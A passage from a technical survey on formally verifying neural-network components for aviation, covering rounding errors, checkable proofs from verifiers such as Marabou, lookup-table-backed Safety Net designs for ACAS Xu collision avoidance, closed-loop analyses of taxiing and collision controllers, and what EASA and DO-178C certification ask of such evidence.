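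The worst-case limit on the rounding error of a sum depends on the size of the terms rather than the size of the result. In 32-bit floating point, the limit for 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is about 4, although the exact result is 1. For a sum of 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, it can reach 0.06, and the next layer may enlarge the error. Actual errors are usually far smaller, so requiring a margin that covers the limit can make a true and useful property unprovable. A margin based on differences observed in tests is easier to meet, but the verification result then depends partly on testing.

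The competition's tolerance of 0.0001 should not serve as a ready-made margin, because Ladner and colleagues do not derive it from the networks' rounding errors.

### A fixed order and tests on the device

Interval bounds are also sound for the deployed network if the device always adds in the same order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules. Szász and colleagues regard such strong assumptions as unavoidable, because covering every order would take too much computation.

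Fixing the order of the sums slows the network, because parallel hardware saves time by letting partial sums finish in any order. The team also needs to know every detail of the software, and a library update can invalidate the proof. Precision must match as well. α,β-CROWN, for example, can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and a proof in one format does not automatically cover a network that runs in the other.

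In 2026 the competition's organisers took the weaker measure of fixing the software versions. Ladner and colleagues say this makes borderline results reproducible, but it cannot show whether those results hold on another implementation.

Tests on the target hardware can show whether these assumptions are plausible. A team can run the inputs that come closest to violating the property, several times each if the order of operations can vary, and compare the outputs with the verifier's bounds. An output outside the bounds proves that they do not hold for the deployed network, but passing these tests proves little about other inputs. Trying every input works for a function with one 32-bit input, but with two such inputs it would take more than 580 years at a billion runs per second.

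### Proofs that a small program can check

None of these remedies deals with bugs in the verifier. Proving a large verifier correct would be very difficult, so some researchers have the verifier output a proof that a much simpler program can check. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proof output to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex.

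In the running example, a proof that f(x) is above 0 can start from the opposite assumption, that some output y is at most 0. Write a, b and c for the outputs of ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) and ReLU(x + 0.5). The network then requires

y − a − b + c − 0.6 = 0.

The proof splits into two cases:

- If ReLU(x) is inactive, x is at most 0, so c is at most 0.5. Since y is at most 0 and neither a nor b is negative, the left side is at most 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. It cannot be 0.
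- If ReLU(x) is active, a − x = 0 and c − x − 0.5 = 0. Adding the first of these equations to the network's equation and subtracting the second gives y − b − 0.1 = 0. The left side is again at most −0.1.

For the second case, the verifier only has to record the multipliers 1, 1 and −1 for the three equations. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear constraints, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints have no solution. Without any search, the checker multiplies the equations by these numbers, adds the results and confirms the contradiction. It also confirms that the cases cover both modes of the ReLU and that steps such as "c is at most 0.5" follow from a fixed list of rules.

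Isac and colleagues tried this on 113 ACAS Xu problems for which Marabou had returned "holds". Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the problems. The proofs had 1.46 million final cases, and 77 of them, spread over 16 problems, failed the check. A slower but more precise solver, cvc5, then confirmed each of the 77 in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's verdicts were right despite the errors in its proofs.

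The 5.7% may understate how much producing proofs slows Marabou. For the experiment, the researchers switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so a user who wants proofs would also lose whatever speed those parts provide. Marabou also simplified each problem before it began to record the proof, so the proof did not cover the simplification.

Proofs can also become very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that their size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The quadrotor example in the section on image classifiers had 1.1 billion subproblems, and a proof with an entry for each would be hundreds of times larger than all 113 ACAS Xu proofs combined. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove facts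 that the verifier derived but did not need. Their best method makes proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cuts checking time by 30% to 88%, but adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

Other tools could use similar proofs. Kaulen and colleagues list a paper by NeuralSAT's developers among the growing research on such proofs. A NeuralSAT proof would need a checkable reason for each case that the tool excludes. Verifiers with probabilistic guarantees are further from producing proofs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) predicts that the lack of proof certificates will become an obstacle for them too, and suggests building checkers on existing libraries of formal probability theory.

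### Who checks the checker

Cordeiro and colleagues point out that Marabou's original proof checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic. The checker is much simpler than Marabou, but rounding or a bug could still cause it to accept an invalid proof.

Researchers have therefore rewritten the proof checker in Imandra, a language for both running programs and proving them correct. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a first version that calculates with as many digits as necessary. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) adds a formal proof that the checker's core applies Farkas' lemma correctly. Users still have to trust Imandra and any part of the checker outside the core.

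### What a checked proof leaves open

A correct checker that uses exact arithmetic will reject any false proof, whether the error came from rounding or from a bug in the verifier. But if the verifier misreads the network file or simplifies the problem wrongly before it starts recording the proof, it may write a correct proof about the wrong problem. The checker therefore needs to compare the start of the proof with the original network and property.

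An exact checker would confirm a proof that f(x) is at least 0.1, even though the deployed network outputs 0.09999996 for one input in single precision, so the engineer has to combine the proof with evidence about the platform. Here, the proof and the limit of 0.000001 on rounding error together show that the deployed network's output is at least 0.099999 for every single-precision input from −1 to 1, whatever the order of addition.

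## Collision-avoidance networks backed by a lookup table

Proofs of selected properties don't show that the ACAS Xu networks agree with the table they replace. An engineer can make this agreement a requirement, so that the component must give the table's advice in every situation. No network trained so far meets it completely. The Safety Net design therefore keeps a small part of the table to correct the network:

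1. Before deployment, engineers compare the network with the whole table and list every place where the two disagree.
2. They store the table's advice for those places in a correction table.
3. In flight, a check module looks for the current situation in the correction table. If it finds an entry, the component returns the stored advice. Otherwise it runs the network.

A less accurate network needs a larger correction table, but the component's answers stay the same.

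### Checking 304,000 boxes

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues built the first version in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They divided the input space into boxes whose corners are grid points of the table. A box passes if every piece of advice the network can give inside it is also the table's advice for at least one corner. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives the same advice, such as "weak left", at every corner, so the box passes only if the network gives that advice throughout. In the others, the corners have different advice, and the network may give the advice of any corner.

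DeepPoly, one of the fast bounding methods used for image classifiers, first checked all the boxes, in about 15 minutes per network. It can prove that a box passes but not that it fails. The exact solvers Reluplex and Planet then took 48 to 63 hours per network to check the boxes that DeepPoly left undecided. In most of these boxes, ACAS Xu orders a turn.

The full input space has about 36.8 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues reduced this to 304,000 by fixing the time until loss of vertical separation at 0 seconds and the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second, so that only the distance and the two angles varied. They argue that these speeds are usually the worst case because slower aircraft mostly get similar advice. This argument is too weak for a proof because it allows exceptions, and they say a finished Safety Net would have to cover all situations. At the same rate, the exact solvers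 would take more than 600 years of computing to cover the full space.

The two selected networks agreed with the table on 95.4% and 95.8% of its entries overall, but agreement varied widely. It was lower at short range, where a wrong turn is most dangerous. At distances above 10,000 feet, 95% of the table's advice is "clear of conflict", so a network that always gave this answer would score 95% there.

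Christensen and colleagues report sizes of 162 kB and 39 kB for these networks' correction tables, and 122 MB and 218 MB for the networks. The network sizes are doubtful. One of the designs has six layers of 50 neurons, or about 13,300 weights, which take up 53 kB at four bytes each. More than 2,000 such networks would fit into 122 MB. The text of the 2021 paper also gives only about 4 kB for each correction table. By the reported sizes, the correction tables are much smaller than the networks.

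### The German Aerospace Center's study

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published Safety Nets for two simplified, open-source systems: HCAS, which gives horizontal advice like ACAS Xu, and VCAS, which gives vertical advice like the version for airliners. The team ran the networks at every grid point and recorded each wrong answer, without using a verifier. When the number of possible inputs is finite, testing all of them amounts to a proof.

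One study compared 120 network designs, combining three activation functions, four depths from 2 to 7 hidden layers, five widths from 25 to 200 neurons per layer, and two kinds of output. It trained each design five times. ReLU gave better results than the two newer activation functions, and 3 to 5 layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best. Networks that learned only the best advice usually made less than a tenth as many errors as those that learned a score for every action. Each network was tested on its training data. This is acceptable here because the aim is to memorise a known table, though it would normally be a serious mistake.

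| | Horizontal (HCAS) | Vertical (VCAS) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Points the network gets right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare the combined size of each network and its lookup table with the 4 GiB that a table for ACAS X would need. They report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS.

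This comparison is misleading, because the 4 GiB table covers far more situations than HCAS or VCAS. A plain list of the best advice for every grid point, at one byte each, takes 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS. Both lists are smaller than the Safety Nets that replace them, mainly because the correction table uses 210 to 280 bytes per entry. It has to store each point's coordinates in a searchable form, whereas in a full list the position of an entry identifies its point. The researchers expect more compact storage to shrink the vertical Safety Net to about 20 MiB. But the plain VCAS list could also shrink, to 17.4 MiB, by using half a byte per entry, which is enough to distinguish nine kinds of advice.

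The study therefore shows that the method works, but it does not yet show that the method saves memory. The researchers warn that the sizes they report should not be read as estimates for a certified system. For the full range of speeds and distances, they expect about 1.2 billion grid points per horizontal network instead of 53,792. If 40 networks still got 0.35% of these points wrong, the correction table would have 168 million entries and, at 13 bytes per entry, take more than 2 GB. That is about four times the memory of the flight management computer they use for comparison. The error rate could also rise or fall. In the design comparison, VCAS networks typically left a much smaller share of points to the correction table than HCAS networks did, but in the final systems they left a larger share.

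### Between the grid points

When a box passes in the 2021 version, the proof covers every real-valued input inside it, whereas the DLR version's proof covers only the grid points. A network that is correct at two neighbouring grid points can still be wrong between them, like the network with the narrow dip in the first section.

The DLR component avoids this problem by moving each input to the nearest grid point before it consults the correction table or the network, so the network receives only grid points. Without this pre-processing step, the guarantee would apply to almost no real encounters, because they rarely fall exactly on a grid point. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes the same approach for ACAS Xu networks, with rounding that preserves the table's grid points, and reports acceptable accuracy.

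Rounding the inputs makes the component predictable, but the advice is then for a slightly different encounter. The HCAS grid has a point every 9 degrees for each angle, so the rounded direction can be off by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 5,000 feet away, this is a sideways shift of about 390 feet. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) defines a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so a shift of 390 feet can make the difference between a near collision and a safe pass. Rounding can also change the distance. An intruder at 6,000 feet is halfway between the grid points at 5,000 and 7,000 feet, so the rounding error is 1,000 feet, or 2.5 seconds at a closing speed of 400 feet per second.

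To support a claim about every real encounter, an engineer therefore needs three further pieces of evidence:

- The rounding code always picks the intended grid point, including where an angle jumps from 180 to −180 degrees.
- The component detects inputs outside the grid, and the system has a safe response to them. HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, so any other speed is outside.
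- The advice for a grid point is safe for every encounter that the component rounds to it.

The third needs a model of how the aircraft move, because a comparison with the table cannot provide it.

The original system doesn't round in this way. It interpolates, which means that it calculates scores between grid points from the scores at the surrounding ones. Jeannin and colleagues point out that interpolation can produce advice that the table gives at none of the corners. In this invented example, the lowest score wins:

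| Action | Left corner | Right corner | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak left | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Weak right | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Clear of conflict | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Halfway between the corners, the original system would advise "clear of conflict". A network with the same output would fail the 2021 box test, while one that output "weak left" would pass. The DLR component would also advise a turn there. So neither Safety Net guarantees the same advice as the original system between grid points. It isn't obvious which advice is better, but an assurance case should not describe either design as equivalent to the original system.

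The DLR networks also discard the scores, so when sensor readings are uncertain, the component cannot average the scores over several possible states the way ACAS Xu does.

The point-wise check gives better evidence about rounding than the box-wise one. The box proofs do not cover rounding in the deployed network, whereas a team that checks points can run that network on every input it will ever receive. At the speeds that Christensen and colleagues measured on a workstation processor, this would take about 43 seconds for HCAS and 28 minutes for VCAS. An aircraft computer would be slower, but the team could still repeat the full check on it after every software update. The result holds as long as the device always adds numbers in the same order.

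### The assurance argument

Authorities have accepted the ACAS Xu tables as part of the standard for the system, so Damour and colleagues treat them as the complete specification for the component in their 2021 design. The comparison finds every place where the network departs from this specification, and the check module uses the table's advice there. They argue that the component therefore meets the specification everywhere and that its verification is complete.

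This argument is much stronger than the usual one for a trained network, where the developer tests a sample of inputs and has to show that the results carry over to the rest. In the DLR version, every grid point is tested. Christensen and colleagues conclude that the design meets several of EASA's objectives for machine learning by construction, no matter how inaccurate the network is.

The full assurance case of Damour and colleagues has 120 elements, including "defeaters", which describe circumstances that could make a conclusion false. One defeater is that agreement with standardised data may not be enough to show that the component is fit for use. The researchers address this by comparing the component's behaviour with that of the original tables in simulated encounters. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022)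 develop the argument into reusable patterns. They based these on a draft industry standard and warn that parts may have to change to fit the final version.

The argument relies mostly on the table, the rounding step and the check module, rather than on the network. This is an advantage because the last two are conventional software that engineers can review line by line, though they still need care. For example, if the correction table stores an angle as a 32-bit number and the check module looks it up as a 64-bit number, the two values may differ in the last digits. The module would then find no entry, and the network's wrong answer would go uncorrected. Numbering the grid points and looking them up by those integers would prevent this.

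### Errors in the table

A component that reproduces the table also reproduces its mistakes. Jeannin and colleagues looked for such mistakes in a 2015 version of the ACAS X table for airliners. They used the equations of motion to work out when each kind of vertical advice is safe, confirmed the result with a theorem prover, and compared it with the table at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. If the pilot took three seconds to react, the table's advice could lead to a near collision at 2.3% of the points, or about 15 billion, although safer advice was available.

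In one case, the ownship was climbing and would have passed through the intruder's altitude. The table's advice not to climb put the ownship on a collision course, and the aircraft nearly collided about 20 seconds later. The main cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the ACAS X developers then set out to improve. A Safety Net built on the earlier table would have reproduced this error, even with a complete proof that it agreed with the table.

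The 2.3% is not an accident rate, because the analysis assumes that the intruder flies straight and that the pilot follows the first advice forever. The real system can issue new advice every second and would correct many of these cases in time. It also adjusts the table's scores in flight, for example near the ground, which the analysis leaves out. Still, the result shows that proving the component matches the table does not prove that the table is safe, which needs separate evidence.

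A Safety Net inherits other limits from the table. *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* (Perotto, 2024) criticises the table for forcing continuous observations into artificial steps and for considering only one intruder at a time. Katz and colleagues mention that an early ACAS Xu network sometimes did better than the table because it responds smoothly to its inputs. A Safety Net treats any such improvement at a grid point as an error and replaces it with the table's advice. This is a reasonable trade-off for a component that regulators must approve, since nobody has to decide case by case whether the network or the table was right.

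### Which components can use the design

Few networks can be compared with a table. In slides on the 2021 project, Pagetti (2022), one of its researchers, calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" because the network replaces something whose right answers are already known. An image classifier has no list of the right labels for every possible image. The remaining-life estimator has no such list either, and it has far too many inputs for a grid.

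The number of points grows quickly even for small networks. HCAS has three inputs per network, and most of the increase from 53,792 to 1.2 billion points comes from letting the two speeds vary. The design is therefore useful only when the table is small enough for engineers to check completely on the ground but too large for the aircraft's memory. The 4 GiB ACAS Xu table is in this range, but the HCAS and VCAS tables would fit on board without a network.

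## Aircraft controllers checked together with the aircraft's motion

A network that matches its lookup table at every grid point, or satisfies all ten ACAS Xu properties, can still lead two aircraft to collide. Both results concern the network's output for a single input, but a collision develops over a minute or more, during which the network gives dozens of advisories and each turn changes the inputs it receives next. Proving this closed loop safe requires a model of the aircraft's motion as well as the network.

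### Working backwards from a near collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 ACAS Xu networks together with the aircraft's motion. They checked whether any encounter that starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just outside the networks' range, can end in a near collision. They count a near collision when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

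The model assumes conditions that favour the system. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each turn advisory exactly and immediately. Sensor noise and slow pilots therefore cannot explain any failure found in this model.

There are infinitely many possible starts, so Bak and Tran begin at the end:

1. They divide all near-collision states into small cells by position, speed and heading.
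2. For each cell, they assume an advisory for the last second, such as strong right, and calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. With a fixed turn rate the equations of motion are linear, so this takes one matrix multiplication.
3. They round the earlier states to a grid and run the networks on each grid point, once for each of the five advisories that could have come before. They keep only the states in which a network really does advise strong right.
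4. They repeat the calculation from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter ends in this cell. If one of them lies beyond 60,760 feet, they have found a complete unsafe encounter.

The first grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 cells. The method only has to run the networks, so their size and layer types do not matter.

Because of the rounding, a "safe" result proves safety only for a component that rounds its inputs, not for the original networks. Bak and Tran replay each unsafe encounter without rounding to see whether the original system fails too. If it does not, they halve one of the grid steps and search again.

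### Four unsafe encounters

The search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which the original system also failed. The paper describes four of these encounters in detail.

| Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Final distance | Course of the encounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | 309 ft | The ownship turns as soon as the intruder is in range but is too slow to get away |
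| 114 | 1,100 | 254 ft | The ownship turns back into the path of an intruder coming from behind |
| 964 | 1,198 | 499 ft | The ownship keeps turning right until the aircraft meet |
| 111 | 390 | under 500 ft | The advice switches from weak left to strong right near the end |

The second encounter is the most worrying. Its starting values imply that the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if neither had turned, but the network advised a right turn every second for the last 54 seconds. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of such systems, the number of near collisions in simulation with and without them, can hide this fault, because a system scores well if it prevents more collisions than it causes.

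In the fourth encounter, the advice switches just as the direction to the intruder passes from −180 to 180 degrees. The intruder has hardly moved, but the network's input has jumped from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. The third encounter violates the limit by less than two feet.

Random simulation would probably have missed the more unusual cases. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million random encounters at equal altitude, and about 17 in every 1.5 million led to a near collision. The fastest ownship in these near collisions flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a near collision with the ownship flying at 882. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, simulation found only about one near collision in 21 million encounters.

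The method also produced a proof that no encounter in the rounded system ends in a near collision when the ownship's speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cells and took 32 minutes. This suggests a minimum speed as an operating limit, with two reservations. First, the deployed component would have to round its inputs in the same way, as the German Aerospace Center's Safety Net does on its own grid. Second, the analysis checks the distance only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the whole 1,000-foot danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

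The unsafe encounters involve an early prototype. Bak and Tran ran only the networks, so their results do not show whether the original lookup table would have failed in the same situations.

### Why the earlier properties could not exclude these encounters

Property 3 requires some turn when an intruder approaches from straight ahead, but it applies only if the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more, and all four ownships were slower. Applying the property to a larger region of inputs would not have helped, because in the second encounter the network advised a turn 54 seconds in a row and would have satisfied the property every time.

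A stricter rule would have to specify the safe direction, which depends on where both aircraft will be a minute later and on the advice the network gives in the meantime. Someone therefore has to work out from the equations of motion which advice is safe in each situation, as Jeannin and colleagues did for the vertical table. A verifier can then check the network against that result.

### An image generator in place of the camera

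The backward search is practical because each ACAS Xu network has only five inputs. A camera image can have hundreds of thousands, and it is hard to specify which combinations to check. Boeing's experimental TaxiNet network uses a picture of a taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. A controller then steers the aircraft back to the line. A proof would have to cover every image the camera could take from a given position, and upper and lower limits on each pixel cannot describe that set. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), no established method can model the range of real images such a system might receive.

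*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studied a small controller for the same task and replaced the camera with a second network. (The first author is not the Katz of the Reluplex paper.) The controller's network reads grey 8 × 16-pixel images from a camera on the aircraft's wing and estimates the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. The steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ.

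The researchers collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each with a known position and heading. They used these images to train an image generator together with a network that learns to tell generated images from the originals. The generator takes as input the position, the heading and two hidden variables with no fixed meaning. The hidden variables account for differences between images with the same position and heading, such as how much of a painted dash is visible. Most verifiers at the time could not handle the generator's layers, so the researchers trained a plain ReLU network to imitate it.

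The generator and the controller, joined end to end, form one network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a branch-and-bound verifier found the smallest and largest steering angles for any setting of the hidden variables. The equations of motion then gave every cell the aircraft could reach in the next step.

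The proof guarantees that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position between the edges, if its heading error is reasonably small. When the aircraft starts within 10 degrees of straight ahead, the set of states it can reach shrinks to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds. The result is inconclusive if the aircraft starts near an edge and points outwards.

As with the generated digits and vehicle images in VNN-COMP, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To see how much this matters, the researchers used a verifier to find the nearest generated image for each training image. The distances were mostly small. However, the test used the generator's own training images, all from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway, so it provides no evidence about rain, dusk or another airport.

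Katz and colleagues leave other weather and pixel noise around the generated images to future work. Adding noise seems especially useful, because a proof for every image within the measured distances of a generated image would at least cover the training images. They also narrowed the range of the hidden variables from ±1 to ±0.8 after their first results, because the generator produced faulty images near the limits. The correction is reasonable, but it narrows the claim, so an assurance case should record it.

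### Measured errors in place of the network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoid modelling images altogether. They ran TaxiNet, which has 24 layers and reads colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, on 11,108 images with known positions and headings. They grouped the positions into five classes and the headings into three, and counted how often the network confused them. It estimated the position class correctly for 62% of the images and the heading class for 70%. The results for heading were:

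| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages replace the camera and the network in a model of the whole system. At each step, the model draws an estimated position and heading at random, the controller steers straight, left or right, and the aircraft moves. PRISM, a program for analysing random processes, calculates the probability that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

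The first two steps are easy to calculate by hand from the published model. An aircraft that is on the centre line and heading straight has a 0.27 probability of wrongly turning right, mainly because TaxiNet often mistakes a straight heading for a left one. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and pointing right, and has a 0.037 probability of turning right again, which takes it past the 35-degree limit. It therefore exceeds the limit after two decisions in roughly one run in 100. The model has only a few positions and headings, so it is better suited to comparing designs than to predicting how a real aircraft would behave.

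Some of its entries are also less certain than they look. TaxiNet mistook none of the 2,101 left headings for a right one, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. The formula for failure-free tests only puts the probability below about 0.14%, with 95% confidence. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the final results, but left out the errors that never occurred in their data. Calculating the intervals took too long beyond four steps.

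### What the system analysis may assume

Both taxiing studies replace the camera with a simpler substitute, which in the second study also replaces the network. Their conclusions apply to the aircraft only if the substitute represents the real component correctly. This follows the general rule of assume-guarantee reasoning that whatever the system analysis assumes about a component must follow from what has been proved about it for the same conditions.

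Suppose the component proof shows that outputs lie in Y for every input in X, while the system analysis assumes that outputs lie in Y′ for every input in X′. The proof justifies this assumption if X contains X′ and Y lies inside Y′.

In a closed loop, the component proof must also keep applying as the aircraft moves. Suppose a controller moves an aircraft towards the centre line by half of its estimated distance at each step, and the component is proved to estimate this distance to within 1 metre whenever the true distance is at most 8 metres. From 8 metres, the next distance is at most 0.5 · 8 + 0.5 · 1 = 4.5 metres. The aircraft is still within 8 metres, so the 1-metre limit applies again, and the same argument holds for every later step. If the proof covered only distances up to 6 metres, it would not apply to the first step of an aircraft that starts at 7 metres.

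Conditions such as lighting have to match as well. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark. The network estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. They then calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centre line within 40 steps, given at least a 90% probability that it started centred and straight.

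| Lighting | Highest error probability |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Mixed at random, as in the full dataset | 0.307 |

Each measured error rate is correct for its own images, but an engineer who used the mixed rate would overstate the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and report little more than half the actual risk in the dark.

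Watson and colleagues also bound the error probability over consecutive periods of operation. If the error probability in each period is at most ε, and each period ends in the conditions that the analysis assumes at the start of the next, then the error probability over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ε = 0.03 and ten periods, this bound is 26%. The periods can come in any order as long as ε is at least the error probability in the worst period.

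### Errors that come together

A system analysis that wrongly treats errors as independent can give a badly wrong result even if the error rate is correct. Suppose tests show that a network misreads 1% of frames, and the aircraft is in danger only if the network misreads three frames in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of misreading any three successive frames is 0.01³ = 0.000001. If they are fully dependent, for example because glare that spoils one frame always spoils the next two, the probability is 0.01, which is 10,000 times higher. If each error is followed by another 90% of the time, the probability is almost as high, at 0.01 · 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.0081.

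Păsăreanu and colleagues gave TaxiNet a check that rejects doubtful images, and 82.1% of the images passed. Heading estimates were correct for 76% of those images, compared with 70% without the check. When an image fails, the system takes another, and it gives up after a set number of failures in a row, ten in the published model. Failures are independent in the model, so ten in a row have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. With a dirty lens, all ten images could fail for the same reason, so the system would give up far more often than the model predicts.

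Engineers can measure how much errors in successive images depend on each other by counting runs of errors in recorded video rather than errors in separate images. They can also include a lasting cause of errors in the system model, as Watson and colleagues do with lighting. But within each lighting condition, their model still draws the error at each step independently, so it would not account for errors that persist because of glare or a dirty lens.

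### The scale of closed-loop tools in 2026

The annual ARCH competition compares tools for closed loops, as VNN-COMP does for single networks, but it does not rank them. In the 2026 edition, which Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) worked on 12 benchmarks, the same ones as the year before. Four of the benchmarks give an idea of the scale:

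| Benchmark | Controller | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 layers of 20 neurons | Keep a safe gap for 5 seconds after the car ahead brakes |
| Cart on a spring | 3 hidden layers | Stay within set limits for 20 seconds |
| Simple car model | 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | Reach a target area within 10 seconds |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 9 networks, each with 5 hidden layers of 20 neurons | Avoid a near collision |

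The tools typically alternate between enclosing all outputs the network can give for the current set of states and enclosing all the motion that can follow until the next control decision. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with a separate program that encloses the motion. Any looseness in one step carries over into the next, so the enclosure can grow until it is useless. CROWN-Reach splits the starting region to limit this growth.

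The benchmark controllers read the state at intervals and hold their output constant in between, but immrax treats them as reacting continuously. A proof from immrax therefore needs a further argument before it applies to a controller that works at intervals.

A proof can also cover a very small range of starting conditions. In the car benchmark, the starting positions fill a square with sides of 0.05, about 10 units from the target, so a proof covers one manoeuvre from almost a single starting point. By contrast, Bak and Tran searched the full range of speeds and directions.

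The tools cannot yet verify controllers that steer by real camera images. Every network in this competition directly receives the system's state, such as positions and speeds, so the tools do not have to model a camera. Sasaki and colleagues add that the methods still cannot handle the very large networks used in many practical applications.

Verifying collision avoidance under realistic conditions is also unsolved, even though the networks are small. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of verification methods for this task that found no existing tool both complete and scalable. Bak and Tran's search covers all speeds but assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that never turns. They describe an earlier method for the simplified HCAS networks that can allow for sensor errors and pilots who react slowly. That analysis took 227 hours of processor time, even with both aircraft's speeds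 fixed.

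## What aviation rules and ISO standards ask of the evidence

An aircraft's maker must convince EASA in Europe, or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, that a collision-avoidance network or remaining-life estimator is safe before the aircraft may carry it. Both authorities developed their approval methods for software that people write line by line.

### Why the usual trace breaks

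The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, requires developers to link every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement. In a conventional heating controller, the requirement "open the valve above 90 °C" becomes a line such as "if t > 90 then open". A reviewer can read that line, and tests can show that both branches have run. Developers have to remove or justify any code that no requirement explains.

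A collision-avoidance network has thousands of weights, and no single one implements "turn when an intruder approaches from ahead", so there is nothing comparable to link to that requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that measures of test coverage also lose their value. Every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test can reach 100% coverage. For the network g from the first section, a single run at x = 0.3 executes every operation in the code but does not reveal the dip at x = 0.

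A verified property links a requirement to the network's behaviour without going through the weights. This replaces only half of the missing trace, because the network may also do things that no requirement mentions, and a verifier checks only the properties that someone has written down.

### EASA's objectives and the tool results that fit them

The second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, gives guidance for machine learning that assists people or works with them. Its central idea is "learning assurance", a set of planned steps to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. EASA already uses the paper's objectives when it sets special conditions for early applicants, although the paper is not a regulation.

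Christensen and colleagues summarise three of the demands as "quantifiable generalization bounds", "requirements-based verification against a formal specification" and evidence that the model is "stable and robust across the entire ODD" (operational design domain). Bezzecchi and colleagues describe several other objectives, identified by number. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods meet such objectives, so the last column below is an unofficial assessment.

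| Objective | Result that could help | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements-based verification | "Holds" for a property that expresses the requirement | Fully for that requirement, if the region covers every condition in which it applies |
| Stability under small changes | Local robustness proofs or reachable sets | Partly, unless the regions together cover the whole domain |
| Robustness in edge cases and adverse conditions | "Holds" for regions at the limits of the domain | Partly, for conditions that an engineer can describe as a region |
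| Limits on generalisation error (LM-04) | Failure rates from random samples, with robustness proofs in support | Partly, if the samples represent real use |
| Performance on independent data (LM-02, LM-05) | Certified accuracy, in addition to ordinary tests | Partly, for the images tested |
| No harmful change between training and deployment (LM-06) | An output margin larger than the rounding error, or a full check on the device | Fully for a property proved with that margin, or for a finite set of inputs checked completely |
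| Data quality (DM-07, DM-08) | None | Not at all |

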